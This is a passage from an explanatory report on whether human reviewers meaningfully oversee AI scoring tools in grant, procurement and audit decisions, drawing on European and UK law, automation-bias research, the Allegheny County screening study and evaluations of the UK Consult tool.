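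Whether the rules apply depends largely on the words "principal basis". An agency can call its tool advisory and conclude that the rules do not apply, even if officials nearly always follow the tool. It is also debatable whether a bid for a contract counts as access to a government programme. According to Washington Technology, procurement lawyer David Timm raised the concern in an op-ed that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation as a high-impact use. In his view, this means they have either not adopted the minimum practices or not disclosed them. The Defense Department, by contrast, has stated in several recent calls for bids that it uses AI to help evaluate them.

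The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a bidder would probably still have to show that the award itself was unlawful. It may help a losing bidder mainly because an agency that follows it will have test results and an impact assessment, which the bidder could ask to see in a dispute.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or comparably serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the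 decision.

Having somebody sign each decision may not be enough to stop it from being "solely" automated. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities state that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. This is close to the idea of substantive review, although the guidelines do not bind courts.

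In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated the score, and argued that it had only provided information while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no way to get a full explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

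The court looked at what determines the outcome. In the German case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose a foundation buys quality scores for fellowship applications from a software company, and its officers reject nearly everyone below 60 points. On the same reasoning, the company's score could count as the decision, even though an officer signs each letter. But the court did not define "strongly", so an officer who follows the score in 70% of cases may or may not fall within the rule. The case also concerned a score from a separate company, so it is less clear how the judgment applies when a funder produces the score it uses.

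The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. An official who signs 400 rejections in four hours would struggle to show meaningful involvement. The Act also allows more automated decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR does, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

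Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

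### Whom these rules leave out

The GDPR protects living people, and its preamble excludes data about companies themselves. A cleaning company that loses a contract because of a faulty score therefore cannot normally invoke Article 22, even if its bid contains named employees' CVs. The UK rules have the same limit. A sole trader is in a better position because a decision about the business is also a decision about a person.

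A researcher who applies for a fellowship in her own name is probably covered. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are personal data. A proposal that reveals its author's expertise seems similar. She would also have to show a sufficiently serious effect. Losing three years' salary probably qualifies, but losing a small travel grant may not. If her university is the formal applicant, as is common for larger grants, the funder could argue that the decision concerns the university rather than her.

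The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, access to education, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits, but not the evaluation of bids or research proposals. Selecting someone for a fellowship that amounts to a job might count as recruitment, but awarding an ordinary project grant would not. Most of the tools in this field could therefore remain outside Article 14 even after December 2027, though a public body can still write the article's requirements into a purchase contract.

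Company bidders in the EU must rely on procurement law instead. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a losing bidder can ask for the reasons for its rejection and the relative advantages of the winning bid, and the authority must reply within 15 days. The directive doesn't require a person to have made the assessment, but a council that knows only that the software gave one bid 71 points and another 68 will struggle to explain those advantages. Tillipman expects much the same difficulty in American courts.

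A charity that software selects for audit probably has the least protection. It is usually a legal person, so Article 22 does not apply, and it has no award or rejection to challenge. The ministry may not even have to tell it that software was involved. Unless national law gives it more rights, the charity depends on the ministry's staff to notice a mistaken flag before the audit starts.

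## What human reviewers do with machine output

The best reason for having a person review a machine's output is probably that people can draw on knowledge from outside the documents. When software wrongly selects a charity for audit, an official who knows the charity may spot the mistake at once because she remembers that an unusual payment in last year's accounts was for repairs after a fire. If the charity's report does not mention the fire, software could not find that explanation there. The official can also telephone the charity to learn more.

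Criteria such as "benefit to the community" also need interpretation, especially in unforeseen cases. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) describes how hard it is for officials to apply the same rules to everyone and still respond to individual circumstances. He argues that algorithms are suited to applying rules but bad at adapting to unusual cases. A current language model can at least suggest what a vague criterion might mean for an unusual proposal, but the funder still has to decide whether to adopt that reading.

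Human review also matters because applicants are owed reasons and someone has to answer for the decision. A rejected researcher can ask a programme officer why she thought the method was weak, and the officer may realise that she misread the proposal. These reasons can justify human review even where people are no more accurate than the software, but only if the officer considered the proposal herself.

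Review can also make decisions less accurate, because a reviewer who can overturn the software's mistakes can overturn its correct answers too. Suppose the software is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × w

Reviewers have to be more selective about overturning the software's answers when the software is more accurate. If the software is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, review lowers accuracy once she overturns more than about 6% of the correct answers. If the software is right only 60% of the time and she still corrects half of its mistakes, she can overturn up to about 33% of the correct answers before review lowers accuracy.

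### Automation bias, selective adherence and anchoring

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. An auditor makes an error of omission if she overlooks a charity's misuse of funds because the software did not flag the charity. She makes an error of commission if she opens an investigation because the software flagged a payment, although the accounts in front of her explain it. In both cases she treats the output as a substitute for examining the evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on the machine, while having to account for their decisions made them rely on it less. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice after seeing the machine fail.

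Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what the reviewer already believes. An officer who thinks new charities are risky may accept a low score for one without checking, but reread the proposal if the score is high. Her corrections will then mostly lower new charities' scores, even if the software treats new and established charities equally. Green cites research on American courts, which found that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

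Anchoring is the influence of a number that a reviewer sees before making up her mind. She starts from the number and usually adjusts it too little. Suppose two reviewers would have given a proposal 76 and 64 points, an average of 70. The software displays 55, and each reviewer moves a third of the way towards it. They now give 69 and 61, an average of 65, so the proposal loses five points although neither reviewer accepted the software's score. The gap between their scores also shrinks from 12 points to 8, so a funder might wrongly conclude that the software had made their judgements more reliable.

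Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that separate automation bias from selective adherence. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias.

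The second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, had the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold in a country without such a scandal, or in the Netherlands ten years later.

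These experiments tested whether people trust a machine more than an equivalent human adviser. They would have found no automation bias even if participants had followed bad advice from both equally often. The comparison matters to a funder deciding whether to replace an expert's recommendation with a machine's, but less to an applicant, who loses the grant either way if the officer follows a wrong score. Judging a teacher from a prediction and conflicting evidence is quite similar to deciding whether to audit a charity, but much simpler than assessing a forty-page proposal.

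### Reviewing biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased advice. They asked 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

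Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were either neutral or biased towards one group. Because they had to choose three people, their selections nearly always had a majority from one group. The table shows how often White people were the majority in selections for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | White majority among those chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
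| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates recommended | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. At that level, the participants' choices were as biased as the recommendations. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still changed their choices a lot.

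The candidates were equally qualified and participants had no evidence that any particular recommendation was wrong, so this is not quite automation bias. Using the advice to break a tie was reasonable in a single case. The harm appeared only across many cases, and no participant could see that pattern from four scenarios. Likewise, a programme officer who reviews close decisions one at a time may have good reasons for each and still pass on the software's bias towards large universities.

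Résumé screening is one of the closer parallels to shortlisting grant proposals, since both involve comparing documents under time pressure. But the participants were not professional recruiters, had no stake in who got the job, and did not have to defend their choices. Officials who know the field and have to sign the decision might resist bad advice better.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In lending, as in grant-making, an institution decides whom to trust with money, although a lender can eventually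 see whether the borrower repays.

Training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the general public. But cadets may differ from the public in more than their training, and decisions about military force have little in common with reading bids. Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

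### When people and software do better together

Individual experiments give mixed results, so it helps to look at many of them together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well people performed with the AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is:

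g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 420 almost entirely different papers.

| Performance of people with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

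People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The first row matters most to a funder that has ruled out automatic decisions, and it is encouraging. The second row matters if the funder is considering fully automatic decisions, and it suggests that adding a person can reduce accuracy. But to use this result, the funder would have to know in advance whether its staff or its software was better at the task.

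Two experiments in the 2024 analysis show how the result of human review depends on the reviewers' own ability. In the first, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time. Per hundred reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the second, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

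Across the 2024 analysis, too, combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). An experienced scientist who reviews proposals in her own field may therefore improve the scores a lot, while a generalist checking the same scores may add errors.

Of these two examples, spotting fake hotel reviews is closer to document review, but each hotel review is either real or fake, while nobody can look up whether a research proposal deserved funding. Most experiments in the 2024 analysis also asked people to choose from fixed options. This resembles deciding whether to fund or reject a proposal, but it leaves out the reasons reviewers should give applicants. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages can't predict what would happen in a particular grants office.

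The 2026 figures also deserve some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the performance of AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, a limitation they acknowledge. The overall pattern is similar to their earlier findings, which makes a large error in it less likely.

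### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Few gave any evidence that people could do so. Most of the studies he found at the time suggested that they could not, because people struggled to tell good machine advice from bad and usually did worse when they departed from it.

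He argues that these policies can therefore do harm. When critics object to a tool that might be unreliable, an agency that wants to use it can weaken their objection by promising that a person will make the final decision, even though the tool is no better. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who followed the tool.

Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

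Green also points out that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the reviewer can't see how the software produced it.

Green's third objection, that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's rule on risk scores is circular, is less convincing. The court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score, provided the score did not determine the sentence. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. But a score can change the outcome of a few close cases without being the only evidence in any of them. It is hard to find out whether judges, or grant officers, use scores in that limited way.

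Green would require an agency to publish a report before using a tool, showing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the tool works, and that people can oversee it effectively. To test the oversight, the agency would run experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would oversee the tool. It could use the tool only after public review and approval, and would have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

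Under this scheme, the role of software depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests show the tool can be trusted. Software could check, with little human involvement, whether proposals include the required budget form. People alone would judge a proposal's originality if the tool for assessing it had not been shown to work. If the tool had passed its tests, the funder could let reviewers use it, but only with evidence that it improved their decisions.

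Green's proposal would have exposed many of the faults in the tools used on Veterans Affairs contracts and humanities grants. It would be expensive for a small council, which might reasonably rely on tests by a larger public body that uses the same tool for the same purpose. Scoring the experiments is a harder problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* points out that people often disagree about what the unbiased outcome is, so it is hard to show that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer. An agency reviewing research proposals could measure how much the displayed score changed reviewers' decisions, but it would need careful independent assessments to judge whether the changes were improvements.

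### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned public records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one.

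A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong information. Introducing such errors deliberately as an experiment would have been unethical, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores screeners saw with the scores the model should have produced. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Screeners investigated 66% of the calls with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra attention seems to have been justified, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families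 in that range.

Screeners also showed little sign of anchoring on the displayed score in the most serious cases. They investigated calls that should have had a mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw. Anchoring would have led them to investigate fewer of those given a low score. But they did take the tool into account. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have rated mandatory, and afterwards 71%.

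The screeners had several advantages over the people in the less encouraging studies. They had heard the call, so they knew things missing from the model's data. They had the access and time to check the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had miscalculated it. They had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Wilson's participants had four minutes and no information beyond the résumés and recommendations. The two officials who cancelled humanities grants had short project descriptions and no experience of assessing humanities research.

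De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell which of these advantages mattered most, because the screeners had all of them at once. They ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. A funder could face the same question a few years after adopting a scoring tool, when many of its officers have never assessed a proposal without one.

The result is less reassuring for audits, where a wrongly flagged charity needs reviewers to correct a score that is too high. Screeners still investigated more than half of the calls with a mistaken mandatory flag, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to make such corrections. The study also treats the model's intended score as correct, so it shows that screeners noticed bad inputs but not whether they could detect flaws in the model itself.

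Green cited this study as evidence that staff can catch algorithmic errors. The county's experience is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, so it does not refute his proposal. The study shows that human oversight can work in a real public service, and that its success depends on what reviewers know and can look up. It leaves his other objection unanswered, because even excellent screeners cannot settle whether the county should score families at all.

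### How much reviewers disagree without a machine

A funder should compare its software with real reviewers, not an ideal one. In the UK study by Thelwall and colleagues, the best model agreed with individual reviewers (correlation 0.19) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.24).

But funders rarely have to rely on one reviewer. If reviewers' errors are independent and r is the correlation between two of them, the average score of k reviewers has this correlation with the average of a very large panel:

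correlation = √(k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

The model's equivalent figure is 0.19 ÷ √0.24, or about 0.39.

| Who scores the proposal | Approximate correlation with a very large panel |
|---|---|
| Best model | 0.39 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Five reviewers | 0.78 |

Adding reviewers helps because one person's harshness or blind spot partly cancels out another's. Running the same model five times removes only the random variation in its answers. If it undervalues plain writing, it will probably do so in every run and for every applicant. People can share biases too, and the gain from a larger panel would then be smaller than the table suggests. It would also be smaller if all the reviewers saw the software's score first and moved towards it.

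A large panel's average also measures only shared opinion. One reviewer may favour a safe project and another a risky one because they disagree about what public money is for. The funder has to settle that disagreement openly. A model's score would hide it, because the score also depends on a weighting of safety and risk that nobody at the funder chose.

Low agreement among human reviewers is a good reason for a funder to change how it reviews proposals, but it has options besides software. It could pay for a third reviewer when the first two disagree, or define its criteria better. It could also use a lottery to choose among proposals that reviewers cannot reliably tell apart. A lottery is cheaper than a panel or a model, and it gives no advantage to applicants who know how to write for software.

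## What the reviewer should see, and in what order

Reviewers tend to anchor on a score they see first, so the screen layout alone can change their decisions. A hypothetical audit case shows what a better order might look like.

A small charity runs a lunch club for a ministry. The ministry holds three documents from the charity: its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. One of the ministry's grounds for an audit is that the accounts do not explain a payment to someone connected with a trustee. Software has flagged the 2025 report on this ground, but the audit officer cannot see the flag yet.

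| Step | What the screen shows | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The criterion and all three reports | Reads them and sees nothing odd about £18,400 for a new kitchen |
| 2 | A blank form | Records "no audit" and her reasons, which the system then locks |
| 3 | The flag, with a passage from page 11 of the 2025 report naming the kitchen firm's owner | Realises that he is the treasurer's brother |
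| 4 | A notice that the software read only 20 of that report's 31 pages, and that it flagged one document of three | Returns to a note on page 27, which mentions three quotes and says the treasurer took no part in the choice |
| 5 | Three unticked options: audit, no audit, ask for more information | Asks for the minutes of the trustees' meeting and writes down why |

The software found a connection that the officer had missed, and without it she would have closed the file. She found an explanation that the software had never processed, but if she had seen the flag first, she might have gone straight to page 11 and ordered an audit.

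Hiding the flag works only if the officer cannot guess it. If every charity in her queue is flagged, she knows the flag is there before she opens a file, so the queue also needs some unflagged charities.

### Judgement before advice

Much of the research on this starts from *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or click to request it. These "cognitive forcing" steps are meant to make people think before they accept advice, and people who went through them accepted wrong advice less often than those given ordinary explanations.

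Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance on the AI, so a funder that picks a review screen by staff satisfaction may pick the wrong one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested timing directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In two experiments, people judged defendants and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came first. The participants were not judges, but weighing evidence against someone is closer to an audit decision than choosing ingredients is.

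Judging first can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The officer in the lunch club case could have defended her first answer and ignored the treasurer's brother. The form should therefore ask for a reason whether she changes her answer or keeps it despite the flag.

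An evaluation by the UK's transport ministry shows how much the order may affect a tool's apparent accuracy. Its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) uses language models to label the public's written comments with themes. The ministry measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.75 against labels that people had produced without seeing the tool's. It scored 0.93 when reviewers saw the tool's labels and corrected those they disagreed with. The two tests used different comments and themes, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. But a supplier that quotes only the second kind of score is probably overstating how well its tool agrees with independent readers.

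*Scholastic* (Hong, Ruppert and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with researchers who interpret documents closely, many of whom thought AI was appropriate only after they had made some progress themselves. This is evidence of what they prefer, but it doesn't show that working in this order improves decisions.

Letting reviewers request advice is gentler, but they may never ask. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, first tried a tool that worked this way. According to OpenAI, which supplies the model, few clinicians used it because they had to ask for help and it interrupted the consultation. The next version ran in the background and commented on what the clinician had written. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors than colleagues without it, but nobody compared different timings, so the gain may have little to do with giving advice after the clinician writes.

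The main drawback is reading time. At 240 words a minute, three reports of 6,000 words each take 75 minutes, while checking one flagged passage might take five. If the ministry considers 80 charities for its 40 audits, reviewers would spend 100 hours reading instead of about seven. The extra time seems reasonable before an audit that could occupy a small charity for weeks, but it would be wasted on sorting documents by topic.

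### Explanations, quoted passages and counter-evidence

A written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

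The screen should therefore show the passage before the rationale. The officer needs to see the sentence about the kitchen firm on the page where it appears, with the paragraphs around it. Software can also search the document for the quoted words and hold back any finding whose quotation isn't there. This would catch the kind of invented reference that Trax alleges in its dispute with the US Army, but not a real quotation that fails to support the conclusion.

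Highlighting also draws attention away from the rest of the document, and it cannot prove that something is missing. No passage can show that the accounts fail to explain a payment, for example, so for findings like this the screen should list the pages the software searched and the terms it looked for.

Counter-evidence is a partial remedy. The ministry can have the software search separately for passages that would defeat the flag, such as any mention of quotes or of a trustee leaving the room. Reviewers at the transport ministry do something similar by reading a random sample of comments for themes that the tool missed, which took an average of 160 minutes per 100 comments. They also found places where the tool had "read too much between the lines". I know of no good test of machine-generated counter-evidence in audits or awards, and a language model asked for objections will usually produce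 some, even against a sound flag.

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The "10th Juror"*, show that software can keep a detailed record of how it reached a verdict. Their system looks for biased sentences in Dutch government documents and stores the legal material it retrieved, several separate assessments and a rationale for the verdict. If an assessment is missing or unreadable, the system sends the sentence on for closer examination instead of clearing it. The tests measured how well the system detected bias, not whether officials would make better decisions when they can see this record.

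### What the software did not read, and how certain the result is

A notice that the system left some pages unread prevents a reviewer from mistaking a partial reading for a complete one. It would have given staff at Veterans Affairs good reason to doubt labels based only on the start of a long contract.

The best evidence for such notices is indirect. Crisan and Correll (2021), in *User Ex Machina*, simulated changes that users make to topic models, an older technique that groups documents by the words they share. Changing how the text was prepared, such as by removing rare words, altered the results most, but charts of the results did not always show this. Crisan and Correll ask designers to show a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

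A notice listing the pages the software did not read is easy to produce, because software can log what it processes. But staff soon stop reading a warning that appears in the same words on every case. "Pages 21 to 31 not read", with a link to page 21, is more useful than a general caution that AI can make mistakes.

The screen should also give the number of documents, because "33% flagged" sounds like a finding about the lunch club, while "one of three documents flagged" shows how little evidence there is. The Wilson interval for the underlying rate runs from 6% to 79%. An officer may find so wide a range unhelpful, but it accurately reflects what three documents can show.

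The model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a label is correct. The transport ministry's team had hoped to use it to warn reviewers about doubtful labels, but the model gave almost complete confidence to every yes-or-no answer they tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong. Results from past checks would be more useful to the officer. For example, the screen could show that people upheld 12 of the last 40 flags of this kind.

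The wording of an automated answer also affects how readily people accept it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less and were more accurate, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

### No default answer, and the whole file

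If the screen opens with "audit" already ticked, the officer can agree with one click but has to do more to disagree. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found that pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. Most of those studies concerned choices such as insurance or organ donation, so the effect on a trained auditor could be smaller. Leaving the options blank protects against this effect and adds only a second or two per case.

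Giving the officer the full file takes more work, because bids contain trade secrets and charity records contain personal details, so the institution has to control who opens them. But without the file, she can only judge whether the machine's summary sounds plausible. The call screeners in Allegheny County were in a better position because they could check the county's records. The officer also needs the authority to act on what she finds.

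### Tillipman's four conditions

Tillipman proposes four conditions for AI output in US contract awards:

1. It gives its rationales in a form that people can read.
2. It fits the evaluation criteria in the call for bids.
3. It links each conclusion to the content of the proposals.
4. Evaluators can question, revise, supplement or reject it, in a way that reflects independent judgement and not "cosmetic editing".

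Software fails the second condition if it gives points for the phrase "quality management system" when the call requires only reliable cleaning. It fails the third if it reports a score of 71 without page references.

The experiment on explanations suggests that readable rationales are the weakest of the four protections, and that they may do harm without the links to the text. A screen could also meet all the conditions and still show its recommendation before the bids, or not disclose that the software had read only half of each bid. A public body that adopts Tillipman's list should add rules that the reviewer sees the bids before the recommendation and is told how much of each bid the software read.

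The fourth condition partly depends on the purchase contract. Tillipman advises agencies to secure enough information to understand how a tool applies the criteria, and the practical ability to override it. She doubts that many will succeed, because the government is buying AI cheaply on the suppliers' standard terms and often has little leverage to change them.

### How officials check the Consult tool

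The UK government's Consult tool is a working system with published measurements of human review. The government's Incubator for AI built it to analyse responses to public consultations, of which the government runs about 600 a year. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials revise and approve the list, and a language model then labels every response with the themes it contains.

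*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live use of the Consult tool, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials read a short list of themes, a longer list and some example responses, then asked an engineer to merge, split or reword themes. They repeated this until everyone agreed. Three examples per theme were too few for the officials to judge whether a theme was sound, so the team raised the number to ten.

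The officials were happy with the final list but found the work exhausting, partly because they could not edit the themes after approving them. Later they thought they should have trusted the original, longer list of themes more. They may have been right, since it covered many of the responses that did not fit the final themes.

Six reviewers then checked the labels. The screen showed one response next to the list of themes, with Consult's choices marked. The reviewer corrected them if necessary and saved the result. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger trial with the Department for Work and Pensions, in which reviewers checked 87,738 responses on the same kind of screen.

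| | Scottish Government | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers checking labels | 6 | 125 |
| Responses whose labels the reviewer left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| F1 between Consult and one reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| F1 between two reviewers | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation | 0.710 |
| Median time per response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

The short review times are consistent with reviewers having read the responses. In the Scottish trial, responses that took 20 to 30 seconds to review averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds. Reviewers also spent longer on long responses and changed more of the labels on them. But 20 to 30 seconds would be far too short for reviewing a 6,000-word annual report.

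### The limits of the evaluation

Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reported that officials "manually reviewed" all 2,000 responses to the Scottish consultation. The officials could already see Consult's labels as they reviewed. The F1 scores therefore measure how much reviewers changed those labels, and a reviewer who left every label unchanged would have given Consult a perfect score.

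The Incubator for AI concludes from the larger trial that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers' 0.710 with each other comes from the first phase, and Consult's 0.816 comes from the second, after policy experts had given further feedback on the themes. The phase could make a large difference. On responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other, and 0.86 in the second. A fair comparison would use the same responses and themes for both figures.

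The Incubator also checked for bias. Reviewers changed the labels on 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of those from people who did not. The similar rates are reassuring about errors that reviewers noticed, but they cannot reveal mistakes that Consult made more often for one group and reviewers accepted.

Consult was also poor at identifying responses that did not fit the list. In the Scottish trial it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had labelled a response that gave a reason as giving none.

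A comparison from a later consultation, on the water industry, unfairly favors the tool in a different way. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group of people that agreed with each of the others exactly 55% of the time could have scored up to 77.5% on Consult's measure.

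Experts needed 22 hours to check the results for more than 50,000 responses, according to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). At 20 seconds per response, 22 hours is enough for about 4,000, or 8%. DSIT, the department responsible for the tool, Consult, has promised that officials will always review how it sorts responses. In a consultation this large, that can hardly mean reading every response.

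### Counting opinions and judging organisations

Checking a sample may be enough for a consultation, because officials mainly want to know which concerns are common. On one question in the Scottish trial, reviewers added 216 labels and removed 148, but no theme moved more than one place in the ranking. The transport ministry made formal checks of individual labels optional for its own tool and had reviewers spend their time on the list of themes. DSIT's official record, *Consult*, describes the tool's output as an initial indication of the themes, to be followed by further analysis.

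An award or an audit depends on the individual label, so errors that cancel out in a count can still harm the organisation concerned. A ministry that reuses Consult's screen for audits therefore needs to check every label that could lead to an audit, and to have the officer read the reports before seeing the label.

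## Which cases a person sees: screened-out proposals and audit selection

Checking every label that could lead to an audit protects charities that the software wrongly selects, but it does not help the ministry find those the software wrongly leaves out, because no officer opens their files. In proposal screening, the applicants who most need human review are those the software rejects. A well-designed review screen can improve decisions only about the cases it shows, so an institution also has to choose which cases to show.

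### Four routing rules

An institution can have people review every case, only the rejections, only the uncertain cases, or the flagged cases plus a random sample of the rest.

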